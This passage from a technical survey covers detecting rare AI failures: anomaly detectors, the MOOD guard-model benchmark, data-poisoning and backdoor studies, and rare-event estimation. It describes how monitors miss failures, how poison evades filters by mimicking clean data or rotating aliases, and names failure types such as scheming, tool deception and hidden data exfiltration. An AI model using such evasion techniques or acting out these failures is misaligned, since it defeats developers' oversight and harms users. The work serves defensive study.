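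The detectors did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model from Meta. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report that the whole-batch score averaged 0.79 on this model and the best single-item score averaged 0.76. The next table gives the AUROC for each type of question, averaged over detectors.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's behaviour? |
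|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of five tasks) | 0.90 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob in the last three rows, so the low scores there are not evidence against the detectors. The population questions are better evidence of failure, because Llama did learn Bob's behaviour there and detection was still no better than chance. This result is complicated by a shift in the correct answer, which was almost always yes on Alice's easy questions and no on her hard ones. But Mistral's detectors scored 0.91 despite the same shift.

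EleutherAI found that the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained most of these differences. It measured their separation as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations over all directions. Llama's separation was smaller than Mistral's. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

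A simple calculation that assumes the 4,096 activations are normally distributed with equal variance gives nearly the same thresholds. With S = 0.01, the centres are 6.4 standard deviations apart, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance is only about 0.62 because the distance also includes ordinary variation in the other directions. With S = 0.1, the centres are 20 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is about 0.999. The close match is partly luck, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

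Changing the score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers also tried estimating how the answer would change if they replaced parts of the activations with their averages, which is closer to ARC's idea of a reason. The results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance but were no better overall, and combining the two kinds of information didn't help.

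EleutherAI called its results discouraging and made the work a lower priority. It concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

Even the original AUROC of 0.95 would be too low for rare failures. If the scores of affected and unaffected items follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC determines the recall at any false positive rate.

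| AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.87 | 23% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 33% | 16% |

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that measures the reason for an output more directly. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each one affects the model's loss (a measure of error) on the new output and on a few trusted examples. If the outputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation suggests an anomaly. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor that researchers had planted in language models, but the evidence for anomalies that arise by themselves is still preliminary.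 Keenan and colleagues also note that someone can defeat an activation-based detector by optimising against it.

### MOOD: a test with unfamiliar failures

Developers often screen conversations with a guard model, a classifier trained to label them safe or unsafe. Testing how well a guard model recognises new kinds of failure requires failures that are missing from its training data. These are hard to find for existing guard models because their training data are vast.

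Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solved this by training their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. They call the benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution". It has seven test sets, each with a type of failure that they had tried to exclude from the training set:

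- Jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into answering a harmful request.
- Missing-tool deception, in which the assistant pretends to have a tool or claims that a failed action succeeded.
- Hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing the user's data to someone.
- Insecure code.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection.
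- Extreme sycophancy, or lavish flattery in place of truthful answers.
- Controlling responses, which steer users towards choices that harm them.

In the last three sets, the prompts resemble those in the training data and only the responses are unfamiliar.

Feng and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of a familiar kind. They then measured recall on the failures. To combine a guard model with an outlier detector, they added the two scores:

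combined score = guard score + λ × outlier score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and used none of the seven new types to choose it. The perplexity detector was a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The Mahalanobis detector used the guard model's activations at the last token, with safe training conversations as its reference set.

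The results below are for detectors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing-tool deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
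| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both outlier detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% when the familiar conversations in the first row are included, and from 31% to 39% over the seven unfamiliar types alone. Nearly all the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling responses. Recall on insecure code and missing-tool deception stayed below 1%.

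Some of the failures may not have been entirely new to the guard model. Feng and colleagues had a language model search the guard model's training data for each type, and it flagged controlling responses in 7.8% of the conversations and each of the other types in less than 3%. They attribute most of these matches to errors by the language model. Any genuine examples of controlling responses would help explain why the guard model alone caught 83% of them.

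Adding outlier detectors mattered more than the size of the guard model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The detectors raised average recall by five to eight percentage points for five of the six models tested, but by only 0.4 points for the largest Gemma model. Feng and colleagues suspect that poor training settings caused the smaller gain.

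Two other approaches worked less well. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave an average recall of 37.1%, lower than that of a single model, because the five gave very similar scores. Prompting a model to rate its uncertainty about a conversation and adding that rating to the guard score raised recall to 41.2%.

The gain from outlier detection also shrank at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. That threshold is uncertain because only about 11 of the 2,160 safe conversations lie above it. A search for very rare failures would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000, and 2,160 conversations are far too few to set a threshold for that.

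The 1% false positive rate holds only for familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues tested harmless but unfamiliar ones by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. If 1% of a developer's traffic were harmless and in a language missing from the reference set, the Mahalanobis combination would produce about twice as many false alarms as planned.

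Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set reduced the share of Swahili test conversations it flagged to 7.6%, without lowering average recall on the failures. That rate is still well above the intended 1%, and a developer has to discover each harmless kind of conversation before adding examples of it.

The same detector flagged nearly all of the Swahili conversations and almost none of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues examined the activations of their largest Qwen guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, with many of the unfamiliar failures near it too. Their explanation is that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. New conversations can therefore have activations close to those of familiar ones, as with Llama's population questions.

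More varied training data might reduce the need for outlier detection. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on the original data plus six of the seven new failure types and tested them on the remaining one. They compared each model with a group of guard models whose training each included only one of the six, counting a failure as caught if any model in the group flagged it. For the Gemma 2 9B models, combined training raised recall on scheming from 58% to 82% and on hidden tool use from 24% to 41%. It lowered recall on jailbreaks from 69% to 61%, and recall on insecure code was still only 2%.

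### How averaging hides a few bad tokens or steps

The perplexity detector did well on sycophancy but not on either kind of tool deception. Feng and colleagues looked at individual conversations to find out why. In a sycophantic reply, flattering words made a large share of the tokens improbable. In an example of missing-tool deception, a user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a function that calculates mortgage payments. Only a few tokens were improbable, so they had little effect on the average over the whole conversation.

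The same dilution happens in long agent sessions. Suppose a session has 200 steps whose scores are independent and normally distributed, and the developer sets a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary sessions. The session's score could be the mean or the maximum of its step scores.

| Anomaly in a session of 200 steps | Recall using the mean | Recall using the highest step |
|---|---|---|
| One step raised by 5 standard deviations | 2% | 87% |
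| Every step raised by 0.5 standard deviations | nearly 100% | 7% |

The mean step score works for a slight change throughout a session, such as flattery, and the highest step score works for a single bad action. Higher criticism, applied to the step scores from one session, could detect both if the developer knows the distribution of scores for ordinary steps and accounts for the correlation between steps.

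In Feng and colleagues' tests with the Mahalanobis distance, averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens gave an average recall of 39.3%, hardly better than the guard model alone. Taking the largest value of each activation gave 40.6%, and using only the last token gave 44.8%. Avoiding the average doesn't fully explain the last token's advantage, because with activations from the model before its guard training, the last token did no better than the average (39.4% against 39.3%). Guard training teaches the model to make its judgement at the last token, so the activations there probably carry more information about safety.

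Advani (*Trajectory Guard*, 2026) encountered dilution when looking for faulty plans by AI agents. He had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into valid sequences of actions, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a request about a phone contract. He converted each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists over the sequence, and applied three standard outlier detectors.

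The three simple detectors had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Two of them did worse than flagging every sequence in the test, which would have scored about 0.63 because nearly half the sequences were faulty. Advani attributes the low scores to the averaging. His own model, Trajectory Guard, reads the steps in order and also checks whether they fit the task, and it scored 0.92. It differs from the simple detectors in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding the average. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten, which Advani attributes to compressing every sequence into 128 numbers.

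Another way to avoid dilution is to look for the faulty step. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect faulty sequences and identify the first wrong step, so that the agent can go back to that step and try again. But they trained it on examples of known kinds of error, so unlike an outlier score, it isn't a detector of unforeseen failures.

### Test sets made only of failures

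Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of faulty sequences. It caught 86% of the 3,802 sequences in the first and 92% of the 184 in the second. Neither collection contained normal sequences, so a detector that flagged everything would have had 100% recall on both. Recall on such a set is informative only alongside a false positive rate measured on ordinary data.

In the balanced part of Advani's test, Trajectory Guard had a precision of 94% and a recall of 91% on 836 faulty and 1,000 valid sequences, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the valid ones. If one sequence in 1,000 were faulty in real use, and nothing else changed, Trajectory Guard's precision would be about 2%. Half of the data that Liu and colleagues used were also faulty, so precision on them would be similarly misleading.

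MOOD's seven failure sets contain no safe conversations either, but precision can be estimated from its fixed false positive rate. If one conversation in 100,000 is an unfamiliar failure, then at the recall measured for Gemma 2 9B, about one in 3,200 conversations flagged by the guard model alone would be a real failure. Adding both outlier detectors would improve this to about one in 2,600. Harmless but unfamiliar traffic, like the Swahili conversations, would lower both rates. A developer can measure the real precision only by running the detector on a random sample of actual traffic and having people read what it flags.

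## 2023 to 2026: screening language-model training data for very few harmful examples

A developer can also look for failures earlier, by searching the training data for examples that would teach them to a model. Most language models are first pretrained on a vast collection of text, largely from the public web, and then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of example conversations. Outsiders can add to both datasets, because anyone can publish a web page and developers often collect conversations from users and contractors.

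By 2023 researchers had shown that a few bad examples could change a fine-tuned model. Wan and colleagues poisoned as few as 100 of the examples used to train T5, an early language model from Google, and made it treat phrases of their choice as negative. Qi and colleagues found that 10 to 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. Pretraining seemed safer because of its size. Most researchers assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the text, typically 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, this would mean writing 260 million poisoned tokens and getting them all into the training set.

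### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

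They measured the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. As the dataset grows, the poisoned fraction shrinks towards zero, but the backdoor stays about as strong.

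The table applies the earlier formulas to 250 poisoned documents, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and that ordinary and poisoned documents are the same length. The third column gives the approximate distance, in standard deviations, that spectral signatures would need, and the fourth gives the distance needed by a score that already measures the right property. The last column is for a 10% false discovery rate.

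| Parameters | Poisoned share of the text | Distance if the direction is unknown | Distance if it is known | Clean documents for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 1 in 29,000 | 169 | 4.5 | 290,000 |
| 2 billion | 1 in 95,000 | 309 | 4.8 | 950,000 |
| 7 billion | 1 in 330,000 | 577 | 5.0 | 3.3 million |
| 13 billion | 1 in 620,000 | 787 | 5.2 | 6.2 million |

A developer who only wants to remove bad documents doesn't need a low false discovery rate. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard 1.5 million clean documents from the largest training set, but that is only 1% of the text. Recall matters much more. If 250 documents are enough for an attack and 100 aren't, removing 60% of them would stop an attacker who inserted exactly 250, but an attacker who expected the filter could insert 625. An attacker facing a filter with recall r must insert 1/(1 − r) times as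 many documents. At 99% recall, that would be 25,000 documents, still only one in 6,200 of the largest set.

These documents would probably be easy to filter, because long runs of random tokens have extremely high perplexity. The experiment provides evidence about how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, but little about how well an attacker can hide them.

In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the attack succeeded. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's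 public service gave the same pattern.

They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive a realistic programme of later safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also note that more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular situation, might require more examples.

Some kinds of poisoning get harder as the dataset grows, because the attacker needs more poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden fondness for Catholicism. In their experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

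### Filters that read one example at a time

Filters can catch crude poisoning attacks, such as an older one that inserts the nonsense word "BadMagick". Draganov and colleagues tried two filters on this attack. One looked for words that were unusually common in the dataset, and the other used a language model to judge each example. Both filters caught all the poisoned examples.

Well-written poison is much harder to find. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. The poisoned examples were fluent and on topic. The researchers ran three outlier detectors designed for text:

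- CVDD learns a set of typical contexts from the texts and gives high scores to texts that fit none of them.
- DATE trains a network on artificial exercises, at the level of single tokens and of whole texts, and uses its performance to score each text.
- SIK converts a numerical summary of each text into a sparse code before scoring it.

Each detector examined the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together. The researchers set the cutoff to flag 2% of the examples, the true share that were poisoned, which a real developer wouldn't know. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each complete example. The table gives recall.

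| Method | Instructions | Responses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 39% | 14% |
| DATE | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 4% |

Five of the nine detector set-ups found nothing. SIK's 2% recall is what flagging 2% of the examples at random would achieve. The judge did no better than chance. Its precision of 1.7% implies that it flagged about 235 examples, and 235 chosen at random would have included four or five poisoned ones.

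DATE's 40% recall is misleading because it represents only two of five poisoned texts. These counts follow from its 2% precision and the roughly 100 texts it flagged. The researchers had removed duplicate texts before the test, which probably eliminated many identical poisoned instructions.

CVDD on responses was therefore the only set-up that clearly worked, with a precision of 37%. Each poisoned response was a new mathematics question instead of a solution, which may be what CVDD detected. It also flagged 65 (1.3%) of the clean examples. At the same error rates, if one example in 620,000 were poisoned, about one flag in 21,000 would be correct.

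An attacker can give a poisoned example a normal outlier score by copying the subject, vocabulary and style of clean data, because the score depends mostly on these. The harm comes from an association the model learns across many examples. Suppose every poisoned example pairs a common first name with a polite, slightly biased answer. Both are ordinary, and some clean examples would contain both by chance, so no single example is improbable enough to flag, although a hundred of them together would be.

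Draganov and colleagues designed poison to exploit this. They instructed one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions as briefly as possible. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a judge found even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers were ones such as "59°" to a question about converting a temperature. Other models, including models from different developers, still came to favour the target after being trained on these answers.

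No filter flagged more than 6% of this poison, which is similar to the rate for clean data. One filter was a language model told exactly how the attack worked and which target it promoted. One of the few answers it removed from the British dataset was a list of things people forget to buy for parties, which included "bin liners". When another model reworded every answer, the effect weakened but didn't disappear. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, named Ronald Reagan as its favourite on 24% of relevant questions after training on the reworded answers, down from 78%.

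Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and an isolation forest also failed to stop the attack. This is weak evidence against them, because outlier methods need most examples to be clean, and nearly every example in these datasets was poisoned. The failures of the language-model judge and the word-frequency filter are more informative, because the judge had a full description of the attack and the word-frequency filter had a clean version of the dataset for comparison.

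### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

Instead of reading the examples in a suspicious batch, developers might train a small test model on the batch to see what it learns. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case in which this test would miss a backdoor. The title compares the effect to the homeopathic claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment has four steps:

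1. Instruct a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. Every request comes from a user named Michael.
2. Keep only replies that are plain lists of numbers, so that no training example contains a German word.
3. Have the original model continue similar lists for users with other names or no name. These are the clean examples.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the poisoned lists, with or without the clean ones, and then ask it everyday questions.

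The model never answered in German when trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it didn't. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

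The same thing happened in experiments where the poisoned examples were easier to see. In one, the examples used outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the model began to answer other questions like someone from the nineteenth century. Another used examples of a model cheating to pass a grading script. A third used mislabelled handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner.

| Unwanted behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
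|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century manner | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could link the German influence to either. Linking it to the task requires a smaller change to the model, and everyday questions don't involve number lists, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only consistent explanation. The share of the behaviour that the model learns is then

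L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and c is much larger.

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, poison alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison. In the German experiment, about 500 poisoned lists were needed alongside 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't explain every result, since Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

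For the backdoor to work, the clean data also have to resemble the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers to 0%. More clean data weakened the backdoor again once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, and none involved pretraining. Souly and colleagues always mixed their poison with clean text, so their finding that more clean data makes little difference doesn't conflict with this one.

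A developer therefore can't always approve a batch of data by examining only that batch. The 5,000 German lists would pass any check of their language and any trial run on the batch itself, but their effect depends on what else is in the training set. The supplier of the batch may know that better than whoever checks it.

### Comparing the model before and after training

A developer can examine the trained model instead of searching for one document among 620,000, but must then find a prompt that brings out the behaviour. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models directly about their preferences, and a language-model judge flagged a problem in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. The method did much worse on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

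Two methods from 2026 compare the fine-tuned model with the original. CANARY, which Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposed in June, compares their activations. It runs both models on the same 10 to 30 prompts and calculates

S(x) = ‖filtered change in activations on prompt x‖².

The filter is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. CANARY drops features that mainly reflect writing style and measures how much the rest change. The method needs no examples of harmful behaviour, but needs the scores of a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison.

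Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into the fine-tuning data of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The AUROC was 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. Harmless changes to the data, such as a legal persona or random tokens, gave an AUROC of about 0.5. A method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs revealed harm only when contamination reached 7.5%.

The abstract claims an AUROC of 1.000 at 1% contamination on four architectures, but the detailed results include 1% contamination only for the smallest model. At 5%, three of the four models reached at least 0.95, and the fourth, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, reached about 0.82. The score also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when fine-tuning the smallest model used a very small LoRA adapter. LoRA is a common method that takes little compute because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves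 the original weights unchanged.

Another reason for caution is that Parekh's measurements don't fit his formula for the smallest detectable contamination, which gives about 0.3% for this model. The formula assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful data. With his constants, 1% contamination would raise the score by 0.4 standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.62. He measured a difference of 3.28 standard deviations at 1% and 3.67 at 20%, although the difference at 20% should have been far larger. CANARY may be detecting something that these contaminated training runs share regardless of the amount of harmful data. Independent researchers would have to repeat the tests to find out, but Parekh had not yet released the code he promised. He tested no model larger than about 2 billion parameters, and his lowest contamination rate is about 6,000 times the poisoned share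 in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

In October, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested a method that compares outputs. It looks for poison that affects a whole task and has no trigger phrase. A model might, for instance, mention Guatemala in most of its short poems. The method works in two stages:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 candidate tasks and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token. Keep the three tasks on which the models differ most.
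2. Sample 90 responses from each model on each of these tasks. Report poisoning if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's.

The second stage is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. On the Llama models, the poisoned task ranked first in only 12 of 108 cases but was among the top three in 73.

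The researchers trained 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama 3.1 8B and half on Qwen2.5 7B. Each learned from 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The full method reported the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing in that model's summaries of dialogues.

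Many of the attacks the method missed had barely worked. Only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses on the poisoned task, and the method reported the right task for 45 of those. The table shows each stage's results on the Llama models by amount of poison, with 36 models in each row.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Poisoned task in the top three | Planted content found when given the task |
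|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18 | 15 |
| 30 | 2.9% | 25 | 24 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 30 | 25 |

Limiting the search to three tasks controls false alarms. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because every extra task is another chance for a harmless phrase to recur. But the short list is less reliable when models are trained on more ordinary tasks. When the researchers trained 12 of the poisoned models on 40 or 100 ordinary tasks instead of 20, the method reported the right task for at most two of them.

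The poisoned task must also be among the candidates. Without it, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. A trigger phrase would make this problem far worse, since nobody can list every possible phrase. An attacker can also express the planted content in several ways so that no single string reaches 60%. An attack that rotated through five aliases escaped detection.

Sun and colleagues tried using activations to choose the tasks, and the results don't favour CANARY's approach. When they compared activations with the original model's, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, against 73 when they compared outputs. Activations identified all 108 when the researchers could also compare them with those of clean fine-tuned models, including one trained on the same task, but few auditors would have such models. The experiment used a different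 kind of poison and a simpler activation score, so it isn't a replication of CANARY.

### Scoring examples by their predicted effect

A developer who finds that a model has changed still has to identify which training examples to remove. Data attribution tries to do this by estimating how much each example contributed to a behaviour. One common approach compares gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the model's weights. An example gets a high score if training on it would push the weights in the same direction as training on the unwanted behaviour.

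Using a model's activations takes less compute to do this. In 2025 researchers introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Fine-tuning on data whose activations lie further along one of these directions tends to strengthen the trait, so a developer can score the data before training. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with gradients to predict more accurately which examples will produce a trait.

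In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tested their predictions by changing the data and retraining. They studied OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with published training data. One stage of its training used 378,341 preference pairs, each containing a response for the model to favour and one for it to avoid. After this stage, the model sometimes answered harmful requests that it otherwise refused if they came with a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but an automated grader had rated a harmful answer above a refusal in some of the pairs.

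For each pair d, they subtracted the average activations of the rejected response from those of the preferred one, which gives a vector v_d. They calculated a vector v for the unwanted behaviour in the same way, from responses written before and after this stage of training. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

score(d) = (v · v_d) / (‖v‖ × ‖v_d‖).

A pair's score is close to 1 when the pair pushes the model towards the behaviour and negative when it pushes the other way. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers from nearly 8% to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead cut it to 1.7%. Both results were better than those from gradients or a language-model judge. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

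In theory, this kind of score has a large advantage when bad examples are rare, because the developer already knows which direction to look in. If 250 of the 378,341 pairs were bad, knowing the direction would reduce the distance needed to pick out most of them from about 39 standard deviations to 3.8. Xiao and Aranguri removed a much larger group, 8% of the dataset, so their experiment shows that the score can find pairs that matter but not that it can isolate a few hundred.

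The score also treats each pair's effect as independent of the other pairs. In the German experiment, the behaviour required both the poisoned lists and the clean ones. Nobody has yet shown how well attribution works in such cases.

A developer must also know the behaviour before calculating its direction. To find unknown behaviours, Xiao and Aranguri compare many prompts with many training pairs and look for clusters of high similarity, which people then inspect. They discovered the problem in OLMo 2 this way, using random samples of 350 prompts and 350 pairs. The method worked because the bad pairs were common enough to appear in the sample. If only 250 of the 378,341 pairs had been bad, a sample of 350 would have contained none of them about 79% of the time.

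## 2024 to 2026: estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

A developer who knows what a failure looks like still needs to know how often it will happen. With plain sampling, estimating a probability of one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million responses, because the sample has to contain about 100 failures. A sample without failures gives only the upper limit from the rule of three. Since 2024, researchers have tried to estimate such probabilities from a few hundred or a few thousand responses. Some methods make failures more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Others measure milder or more likely cases and extrapolate from them.

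### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers on rare failures estimate different properties of the elicitation probabilities of a set of prompts, where pᵢ is the probability that prompt i produces a failure. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts. One produces a harmful answer half the time, and each of the others does so once in a million attempts.

- The failure rate over the whole set is the average of the pᵢ, or about one in 20,000.
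- The failure probability of a typical single prompt is one in a million.
- The worst prompt has a failure probability of one in two.

The average failure probability predicts how many harmful answers ordinary traffic will produce. The worst prompt matters more if users share prompts that work, since anyone who has it needs two attempts on average to get a harmful answer. A developer who mistakes one of these quantities for another can be wrong by a factor of thousands, even if the method measured it accurately.

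### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a different model that fails more often, then gives each response a weight to undo the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test (the target) gives response x to a prompt, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't. With k responses from the altered model, the estimate is

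P = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k responses.

A response that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the target does gets a weight of 1/1,000. In the example below, the target can respond to a prompt in three ways, two of them harmful.

| Response | Probability in the target | Probability in the altered model | Weight, p/q | Expected number in 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
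| Refusal | 99.99% | 80% | not needed | 400 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.006% | 18% | 0.00033 | 90 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.004% | 2% | 0.002 | 10 |

The 90 copies of answer A contribute 90 × 0.00033 = 0.03, and the ten copies of answer B contribute 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. Dividing the total of 0.05 by 500 gives one in 10,000, which is the correct failure probability. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 560,000 responses for the same precision.

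The estimate's precision depends on how much the weights vary. If the altered model gave only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does, every weight would equal the failure probability and a single draw would be enough to find it, but nobody can build that model without already knowing the probability. A crude alteration can make the estimate less precise, because a response's weight is a product over all of its tokens. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight for a 400-token response has a standard deviation of 2. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, the developer then needs about 55 times as many failures as with equal weights for the same precision.

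### Searching for prompts or extrapolating from activations

In 2024, Wu and Hilton were the first to compare importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's activations, for a problem they called low probability estimation. They estimated how often a small language model would fail over a distribution of prompts, counting it as a failure when the model's most likely next token was one particular token. The models had at most four layers and the prompts were artificial, so the researchers could run billions of prompts to find the true failure rates. These ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

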